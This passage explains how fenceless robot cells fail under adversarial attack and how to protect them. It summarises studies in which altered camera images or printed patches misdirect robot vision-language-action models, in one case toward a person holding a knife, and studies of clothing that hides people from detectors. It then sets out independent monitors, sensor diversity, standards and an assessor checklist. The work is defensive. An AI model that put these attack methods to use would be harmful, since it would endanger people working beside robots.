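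Few people could meet all these conditions. A visitor couldn't, but an insider might, and so might an intruder who controls the connection to the cloud server. Someone with that much access could perhaps send false movement commands directly, but altered images may be harder to notice. ACT's path under attack stayed close to its normal one, so a check for sudden movements could miss the attack.

The physical test used ACT to control a UR3 arm on a mobile base. Amaya-Mejía and colleagues' cell used the same kind of arm. The robot was instructed to cut an apple, but in 4 of 10 trials it turned the knife towards a nearby person and approached them.

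With only ten trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. The team attacked recorded sequences and then replayed them on the robot. A live robot would have taken new pictures as it moved, and the attack would have had to keep up with them. The trials show that a real arm can carry out the misdirected movements, but not how often a live attack would succeed. The paper doesn't report how close the knife came.

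### Patches in the robot's view

A printed patch requires no access to cables or computers on the day of the attack. Three studies from 2026 tested patches against robot models, with different assumptions about what the attacker knows.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, assumed the attacker sees only the start of the job. Their software finds the part of the picture that matters most to the model and puts the patch there. It then computes a pattern that draws the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and changes the arm's path. This takes about 50 seconds on a powerful processor. The attack needs some of the model's internal data, so it wouldn't work if the attacker could observe only the robot's movements.

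The team also printed an 18 cm square patch and stood it in front of a real arm, facing an overhead camera. The patch cut the arm's success rate from 72 to 12 percent on one task and from 58 to 8 percent on the other, over 50 trials of each task with the patch and 50 without. These are the clearest figures in the three studies for a printed patch tested on a real robot.

Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tried to make patches that people wouldn't notice by using an image generator to alter an ordinary picture while keeping it natural-looking. One version of their attack needs access to the full model. The other needs only the movements the model chooses in response to test images, but by default it queries the model over 200,000 times per patch. That many queries is feasible with a model anyone can download, but much harder with one that runs only inside a factory.

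They report success rates of 79.3 to 100 percent, where success means the robot failed its task. OpenVLA, one of the two models they attacked, already failed 23.5 percent of the time without a patch and 39.5 percent with an ordinary picture in view, so the patch's pattern accounts for about 40 percentage points of the lowest result. Half of the OpenVLA results appear to come from simulated runs with patches computed on a model trained on real-world data, although the paper labels them "physical". The real-world test involved one task, putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm froze when the patch came into view and resumed when someone removed it. In another version, the patch made the arm move forward. The paper gives no success rate for either version.

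Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, computed patches on one model and used them against four others without any information about those models. The attacker places a 25 cm square patch under an object, and the robot tends to fail when it handles that object. When the patch was moved to a second object, the failure moved too, and in about nine out of ten failed runs the robot had already handled the first object correctly.

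| Study | What the attacker has | Simulated robots | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Some internal data and the first 30 images | 81% of runs failed | Success fell from 72% to 12% and from 58% to 8% |
| Han and colleagues | The full model, or only its chosen movements | 79% to 100% of runs failed | The arm froze or moved forward; no rate given |
| Liu and colleagues | Full details of a different model | Success fell from 93–99% to 24–50% | Patches disrupted tasks; no rate in the main paper |

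An attack can also use a solid object instead of a flat sheet. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a ball with a computed surface pattern in the robot's view, which cut average task success by 31.2 to 39.9 percent for two models.

### Failed tasks and dangerous movements

All four of these attack studies measure how often the robot fails, so their percentages don't show how often it endangers people. A robot that drops a bottle beside a pot, for example, has failed but may not have endangered anyone.

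*ANNIE* shows that an attack's effect on task success can differ greatly from its effect on safety. Attacking ACT as it placed a cup on a plate reduced its task success to zero but made it break the safety rule in only 20 percent of runs. Attacking Baku as it put an apple on a plate made it break the rule in 70 percent of runs but reduced its task success by only a fifth. A factory that monitored only for spoiled work might miss an attack like the one on Baku.

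Even without an attack, a robot can finish a job unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) describes successful runs in which the arm briefly pressed too hard on something or pushed a nearby object out of place.

An attacker can encourage such behaviour with ordinary objects. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded where a simulated robot's gripper normally moves and placed a risky object there. If nothing happened, their software moved the object closer to the gripper's path and tried again, up to ten times. The robot broke the chosen safety rule in an average of 65 to 95.5 percent of runs, depending on which of six models controlled it. The attacker does not need details of the model or a printed pattern. The rules covered damage to objects, the robot and the surroundings, and the misuse of dangerous items, but not injuries to people.

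A frozen arm is usually safe, unless it is trapping someone or holding something hot over them, but an arm that moves forward when it shouldn't may hit someone. In one set of simulated tasks, Wang and colleagues found that the arm's direction mostly changed by 30 to 60 degrees as soon as the patch took effect. After 300 mm in the new direction, the gripper would be 155 to 300 mm from where it should be, possibly on a worker's side of the table.

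### What the missing fence changes

Behind a closed fence, a misdirected arm can ruin parts and damage machinery, but it normally can't reach anyone. Without a fence, the robot can injure someone only if it makes a hazardous movement and the safety monitor fails to stop it.

Suppose the robot makes a hazardous movement during one in 1,000 entries by a person, and the monitor fails during one in 10,000. These figures are only an illustration. The chance that both happen during the same entry is

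P(both) = P(movement) × P(monitor fails, given the movement)

As with a learned detector backed up by a presence-based sensor, the result is one in ten million only if the two failures are independent. If they sometimes share a cause, the last term is larger than one in 10,000.

| Chance that the monitor fails during a hazardous movement | Chance of both per entry | At ten entries an hour |
|---|---|---|
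| 1 in 10,000 (independent) | 1 in 10 million | Once in a million hours |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | Once in 10,000 hours |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | Once in 1,000 hours |

In the last row, every failure of the monitor coincides with a hazardous movement, which is the worst case consistent with these two averages. Testing the robot and the monitor separately would give the same two averages in all three rows, so separate tests can't show which row applies.

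An attacker who can misdirect the robot at will raises the chance of misdirection from one in 1,000 to nearly one. This makes the chance that the robot is misdirected and the monitor also fails 1,000 times higher, at about one in 10,000, even if the monitor is completely independent. If the same attack also disables the monitor, no protection is left.

### How one cause can affect both

The most direct way for a safety monitor to lose its independence from the robot's model is to share its camera. The attacker in ANNIE controls the images that reach the robot's model. If the monitor uses the same images, the attacker can replace them with old pictures of an empty cell. Even without an attacker, a dirty lens or a frozen image would affect both systems. The UR3 cell's optional obstacle-avoidance mode has the same weakness.

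Separate cameras don't help much if the two systems use similar models with similar weaknesses. Liu and colleagues showed that one patch can disrupt five robot models of different designs, though all five control movement and none detects people. These studies didn't test whether one patch could both misdirect a robot and hide a person. Such a patch would probably be harder to make, since it would have to cause two different errors from two camera positions.

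The scene can also be a common cause of failure. A bright lamp might dazzle both the robot's camera and the monitor's, and a tall trolley might block both views. An attacker could combine two unrelated tricks, by putting a patch under a part on the table and handing a colleague a white helmet, which often hid its wearer from the UR3's detector. The tricks are technically independent, but because one person planned both, the failures would no longer coincide only by chance.

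### When an independent monitor is enough

The main objection to these worries is that a safety monitor stops the arm when a person comes too close, whether the arm is following its program, moving in error or under an attacker's control. In ANNIE's knife trial, a working monitor with a large enough stop zone would have kept the arm still while the person was nearby.

This objection is convincing, and builders already choose a Performance Level without assuming that the robot will usually avoid people. But the monitor protects people from a misdirected robot only under certain conditions.

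The safety system has to detect the person with sensors and software that the attack doesn't affect. A presence-based sensor meets this condition better than a second neural network because a printed pattern is unlikely to fool the sensor. The system's stop signal also has to reach the motors without passing through the attacked model or any computer the attacker controls.

The separation distance has to allow for the worst case, including the robot's full reach, longest tool and highest speed. The UR3's 800 mm separation distance, for example, would be too short if an attacker kept the arm at full speed. The limits on speed and reach therefore also have to be safety functions that the model can't override.

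The job must also allow people to stay outside that distance. If a robot hands parts to a worker, the two have to come close, so the monitor can't stop the robot at every approach. Protection then depends on limiting force and pressure. Those limits may be adequate for a smooth, empty gripper, but not for a robot carrying a knife.

### Thrown and dropped objects

Even a perfect monitor can't stop an object that has left the gripper. *ANNIE* classifies early release as a dangerous violation because a moving object can become a projectile. Opening the gripper is one of the model's four outputs, so altered images could in principle cause a release while the arm is moving.

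The separation formula has no term for a dropped part. Suppose the UR3 lets go of a part 1.2 m above the floor while moving outwards at half speed, with its arm fully extended. The part takes half a second to fall and travels about 250 mm outwards. It lands roughly 910 mm from the base, 110 mm beyond the 800 mm stop line. A person could be standing there while the robot is still allowed to move. The larger stop distances calculated from the gripper would cover this fall, but not necessarily a part that bounces or hot liquid that splashes from a cup.

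Fast arms can throw objects much farther. At 10 m/s, the top speed of the MR-1 arm, an object released horizontally from the same height would land about 5 m away, and one released at an upward angle could go over 11 m, ignoring air resistance. A protective stop could itself throw a part if the sudden braking shook it loose.

Stopping the robot can also leave other hazards. A blade may keep spinning, a welding torch may stay hot, and a stack of parts that the arm has knocked may still fall on someone. The builder has to deal with each hazard separately, for example by limiting the speed of a loaded arm, using a gripper that can't open while the arm is moving, or switching off the tool with the robot. A solid screen on the side where people work may be more useful than another sensor against objects that could fly out of the cell.

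## Protecting the system against attack

Some protections work even if nobody notices the attack. A stop circuit that the robot controller can't access will stop a hijacked arm just as it stops a normal one, whereas software that looks for adversarial patches helps only if it recognises the pattern. A builder should therefore start with the stop circuit and treat patch detection as an extra.

### A monitor the robot can't override

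The safety monitor needs its own sensors, its own processor and its own way of stopping the motors. Usually, the monitor sends two electrical signals to safety inputs on the robot while the space is clear, and the arm can move only while both are present. When the monitor detects someone, it switches the signals off. A cut cable or a dead power supply has the same effect. The robot controller still controls the arm's movements, but it can't switch the signals back on.

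In the UR3 cell, by contrast, anyone who takes over the robot controller can make it ignore the vision system's ROS messages. Universal Robots' control boxes have two-channel inputs for a protective stop, so a builder could wire a separate monitor to them and keep the ROS messages for slowing the robot early. The stop zone would then have to be sized for a robot moving at full speed, because nothing would guarantee that the robot had slowed.

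Moving zones make separation harder because the monitor needs the arm's position. If that position comes from the robot controller, an attacker can falsify it. For example, if the controller reported the UR3's gripper 200 mm from the base when it was at its full reach of 663 mm, the zone would be about 460 mm too small on that side. The monitor can avoid this by taking the position from the robot's own safety-rated functions or by measuring the arm with its own sensors. A fixed zone that covers the full reach doesn't need the position.

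### Advice that can only slow the robot

Many useful cameras will never qualify as safeguards. A builder can still use one safely if its output can make the robot slower but never faster:

v = min(v_monitor, v_advice)

Here v_monitor is the highest speed the safety monitor allows, and v_advice is the speed the advisory camera suggests. If an attacker makes the advisory camera report an empty room, v_advice rises to full speed, but the robot still cannot exceed v_monitor. The attack makes the advice useless without weakening the protection. This holds only if the separation distance is calculated from v_monitor, without assuming that the advice will slow the robot.

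The camera that Bajrami and colleagues used to recommend zone sizes had no connection to the stop circuit, and the two companies allowed it into their cells only on that condition. Someone could still corrupt its recommendations, for instance by walking past repeatedly. But the software pairs each zone with a speed that satisfies the separation formula, so a bad recommendation would reduce output without reducing safety. It would be dangerous only if someone adopted the smaller zone and left the speed unchanged.

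### Two sensors of different kinds

A second camera of the same model in the same position protects against a breakdown, but a pattern, lamp or dark sleeve that fools one camera will also fool the other. Running a second neural network on the same picture adds little protection. The patches that Yan and colleagues computed for one detector also weakened all the others they tried.

| Second sensor, added to an overhead depth camera | Helps against | Remaining weakness |
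|---|---|---|
| Same model, same position | Breakdown of one camera | Anything that deceives the first camera |
| Same model, other side of the cell | Blocked views | Dark clothing |
| Laser scanner at leg height | Glare from above, people hidden under the arm | Arms that reach over the beam |
| Radar or ultrasound | Dark clothing, glare, printed patterns | People behind a metal cabinet |
| Pressure-sensitive floor mat | Anything that interferes with light | People who reach in from beside the mat |

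The rule for combining two sensors matters as much as the choice of sensors. As a made-up example, suppose a depth camera misses one entry in 1,000 and causes two false stops per eight-hour shift, while a radar misses one in 500 and causes six. Suppose also that the sensors fail independently unless someone attacks them.

| | Camera alone | Either can stop the robot | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
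| Missed entries, no attack | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| Missed entries, camera deceived | All | 1 in 500 | All |
| False stops | 2 per shift | 8 per shift | 1 in about 120 shifts |

If the robot stops only when both sensors detect a person, the pair misses more people than either sensor alone, and an attacker needs to deceive only one of them. This rule may tempt a production manager because it almost eliminates false stops. (The figure of 120 shifts assumes that each false signal lasts 10 seconds.) If either sensor can stop the robot, an attacker has to deceive both. At 30 seconds each, false stops then take up four minutes a shift, or 0.8 percent of production time, compared with one minute for the camera alone.

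A third sensor allows a compromise in which the robot stops when any two sensors detect a person. If the third sensor misses one entry in 1,000, all three together miss one in 200,000. If an attacker deceives the camera, the other two must both detect the person, so the system misses 3 entries in 1,000. A single faulty sensor no longer stops production, but the builder has to buy and maintain three.

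Real sensors share some causes of failure, so the true miss rates would be higher than these. An assessor should look for any single action that could blind both sensors and test it.

### Stopping when the data are missing or unexplained

Veo's rule of treating unseen space as occupied also protects against unrecognised attacks. The monitor should also stop the robot when images arrive late, tracking is lost or an unexplained object appears.

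Builders often add a short delay so that a single lost frame doesn't stop production. The separation distance has to account for that delay. At 30 frames per second, waiting for two missing frames takes 67 ms, which adds 140 mm to the UR3's stop distance when the arm is moving at half speed.

After an unexplained stop, the robot should wait until someone has looked at the cell and reset it from outside. If it restarts as soon as the sensor data return, an attacker who dazzles a sensor with a lamp and then switches the lamp off can set the arm moving with a person still hidden beside it. The European Union's Machinery Regulation similarly requires that losing or restoring a power or network connection must not start the machine unexpectedly. The machine must also not drop or throw what it is holding, so a gripper that opens when it loses power would break the rule.

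### Limiting speed and force

If every sensor misses someone, the injury depends on how hard the robot hits them. ISO/TS 15066 models a brief contact as two masses with a spring between them, which gives a highest permissible speed of

v_max = F/√(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R and m_R = M/2 + m_L

F is the force limit for the part of the body, k is that part's stiffness and m_H is its effective mass. The robot's effective mass, m_R, is its load, m_L, plus half the mass of its moving parts, M. For the chest, the specification gives a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, an effective mass of 40 kg and a force limit of 280 newtons for brief contact. If the robot can trap the person against something, the limit falls to 140 newtons, and μ equals m_R because the person can't move away.

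| | Small arm (8 kg moving, 2 kg load) | Large arm (400 kg moving, 100 kg load) |
|---|---|---|
| Chest, person free to move | 0.78 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| Chest, person trapped | 0.36 m/s | 0.05 m/s |

The arms are hypothetical, and the second row assumes that the motors stop pushing at the moment of contact, which makes the large arm look better than it would in practice. A large arm that normally works at 2 m/s would have to run at 15 percent of that speed, or under 3 percent wherever it could trap someone, and few factories would buy one to run it that slowly.

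These contact limits protect a person the monitor misses only if they apply all the time. If a fast arm such as the MR-1 slows down only when the monitor detects someone, it can hit an undetected person at full speed.

Permanent speed and force limits suit small robot arms that have blunt, empty grippers or carry light, smooth parts. They don't suit arms that carry heavy parts, arms that must move fast to be worth using, or any arm with a blade or a hot tool. For those, the builder should keep a fence on the sides where nobody needs to work and use diverse presence-based sensors on the open side.

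### Training detectors to recognise patches

Detector-level defences depend most on recognising the attack. Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021) describe in *Adversarial YOLO* what they believed was the first defence against patches that hide people from detectors. They added a "patch" category to the YOLOv2 detector, then trained it on ordinary photographs and on pictures of people with 160 different patches. The altered detector could report the patch and the person at the same time.

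In 2023, Strack and colleagues used a simpler method for thermal images. They pasted random squares onto the training images and trained the detector to find both people and the squares, without using any real attacks. Some squares were blank, some inverted the image's brightness and some were filled with noise.

The table gives average precision for detecting people.

| Attack | Ordinary detector | Defended detector |
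|---|---|---|
| Colour patch computed for each detector (Ji) | 34% | 80% |
| Simulated warming and cooling pastes (Strack) | 36% | 76% |
| Complex patch that no one could make for a thermal camera (Strack) | 21% | 79% |
| Patches with optimised shape and position (Strack) | 50% | 91% |

When there was no attack, the defences lowered the colour detector's score only from 88 to 87 percent and raised the thermal detector's from 92 to 94 percent. The random squares also made the thermal detector better at finding partly hidden people, which would be useful in a robot cell even without attacks.

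Almost all of this evidence comes from patches that software added to images. Ji and colleagues also tested printed patches, but they give only example images from two scenes and report no success rate. The main thermal test set has only 84 images.

Later tests were less favourable. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the 2025 comparison mentioned earlier, tested the added patch category against many more attacks. Average precision across 11 detectors was 63 percent with this defence and 31 percent without any. On two kinds of patch absent from the training data, it was only 18 and 8 percent. Retraining on a much larger collection raised these scores to 22 and 38 percent. A defence trained on known patches may therefore fail against a new one.

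### Attackers who know the defence

In a fair test, the attacker can study the defence and design a pattern to get past it. Ji and colleagues tested their own detector this way, but with only one method of attack. In the 2025 comparison, attackers who knew the defence could get past most of the defences to a substantial degree. One defence, called PAD, held up well, partly because it uses a large, complex model that is hard to compute an attack against. But PAD needs about 30 seconds per image, long enough for a person to walk 48 m. In tests with printed patches, it also tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image.

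Some defences come with a mathematical proof that patches up to a stated number and size cannot defeat them, but a patterned jacket may exceed both limits. Researchers call these defences "certified", though no testing company has certified them for use on machines. In the comparison, the two certified defences also scored only about 70 percent against ordinary patches, while the best unproven ones scored 87 percent.

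Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested printed clothing on two people who turned in front of a camera. Without a defence, the detector missed them in 96 percent of the pictures. With nine defences tested one at a time, it missed them in 65 to 98 percent.

The best of the nine defences, a detector trained on attacked images, was far less effective against attackers who knew about it. It missed the wearer in only 5 percent of pictures when the clothes were designed to fool an undefended detector, but in 77 percent when they were designed to fool this defence. A builder who tested it only with patterns from older papers would have thought it nearly solved the problem.

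These pictures show people from the side at ordinary camera height, so the percentages don't apply to an overhead camera. But they are still a good reason not to let a patch detector replace any other protection. Its only safe use is to stop the robot when it finds a suspicious pattern. A false alarm then interrupts work for a few seconds, and a missed pattern leaves the cell no less safe than it would be without the detector.

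### Keeping intruders out of the software

An intruder who can change a zone setting doesn't need a visual pattern to fool the cameras. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, which covers the robot itself, added cybersecurity requirements, but only where cybersecurity affects the robot's safety, according to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the American National Standards Institute.

One of the first published assessments dates from February 2026, when the testing company SGS confirmed that the CR 30H, a collaborative arm made by Dobot, met these requirements. It examined six areas:

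- threat modelling and risk assessment
- access control and user identification
- secure communication
- protection of settings
- ports and interfaces
- secure software updates

Several of these would address the weaknesses of the UR3 cell, where a forged message or a changed setting could remove the protection. But the announcement is a press release and gives no test results. SGS sells such assessments and also helped Dobot refine the design. The assessment covers the arm, not a camera monitor a builder adds later, and the list includes no test with misleading sensor input.

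For the rest of the cell, builders can use IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. Under these standards, builders divide equipment into zones with similar security needs and control every connection between zones. In a robot cell, the safety monitor would have its own zone, with one restricted connection to the robot and none to the office network. The series also defines four security levels based on the threat. Level 1 protects against accidental or casual misuse, level 2 against deliberate attacks with simple means, and levels 3 and 4 against increasingly skilled and well-funded attackers. Protecting against a disgruntled insider with a laptop would require at least level 2.

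From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require some of these protections in the European Union. Connecting another device to the machine must not create a hazard. Manufacturers must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must record any intervention in that software or its configuration, whether legitimate or not. The record can show that someone reduced a zone from 800 mm to 80 mm, but someone must read it, or the change itself must trigger a stop, for people to be protected.

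The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including networked cameras and robot controllers. Under the dates adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. Most other duties, such as secure design and security updates, apply from 11 December 2027. A cell installed in early 2027 may therefore contain components that came onto the market before those duties began.

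### Does any rule cover a printed pattern?

Most cybersecurity rules concern access to a system or corruption of its data. A patterned jacket can prevent a vision system from detecting the wearer without any such access or corruption. The camera still sends an accurate picture, the software is the approved version, and the log shows no intervention. IEC 62443, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Machinery Regulation's rule on corruption don't specifically address this case.

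Two other parts of the Machinery Regulation probably apply. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", where the risks make this appropriate. A website was selling T-shirts with printed patterns in 2019, so a manufacturer would struggle to call such patterns unforeseeable. Protective devices must also not be easy to bypass. If a white helmet is enough to hide someone, as it often was in the UR3 tests, the monitor arguably fails this requirement. But both requirements are worded generally, and the Regulation sets no test or pass mark for either.

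The AI Act is more explicit, and its article on accuracy and cybersecurity lists adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, among the attacks that high-risk systems must address where appropriate. Equivalent requirements for machinery are due by August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, cites vision systems that detect humans as an example of the devices affected, but the requirements may not apply to a frozen detector built into a robot cell.

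Until then, passing a cybersecurity assessment says little about whether someone can hide from the camera. The assessor has to test for that separately.

### A checklist for an assessor

The arm should be still or disconnected for any check that involves a person. Checks with a moving arm need a test object in place of the person.

| Check | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| With a test object in the stop zone, command the robot controller to move at full speed. The arm must not move. | A hijacked or misdirected controller overrides the monitor |
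| Trace the stop signal from the sensors to the motors. It must not pass through the task software or an open network. | An intruder blocks or forges the signal |
| Send the monitor a false arm position. The zone must not shrink. | A moving zone relies on data the attacker controls |
| Show each advisory camera an empty cell. The stop distance must stay the same. | Advice has become part of the protection |
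| Cover, dazzle or deceive one sensor at a time. The other must still stop the robot. | Both sensors have to agree, or one trick defeats both |
| Freeze the picture, delay it and remove part of the depth data. The robot must stop within the time the separation distance allows. | Software treats missing data as empty floor |
| Restore the data after each stop. The robot must wait for a reset from outside. | The robot restarts beside a hidden person |
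| Measure contact force at the highest permanent speed, with the heaviest load and the real tool. | A missed person suffers a serious injury |
| Have people enter in helmets, hoods, patterned clothes and printed patches, including patches on top of the head. Use patterns computed for the installed detector if possible. | Clothing hides a person from a learned detector |
| Try to change a zone setting and install an old software version without authorisation. Both attempts must fail and appear in the log. | An insider or intruder weakens the monitor |
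| Compare the current zones and software versions with the approved ones, and ask staff about any recent rise in false stops. | Staff have reduced the protection to keep production going |
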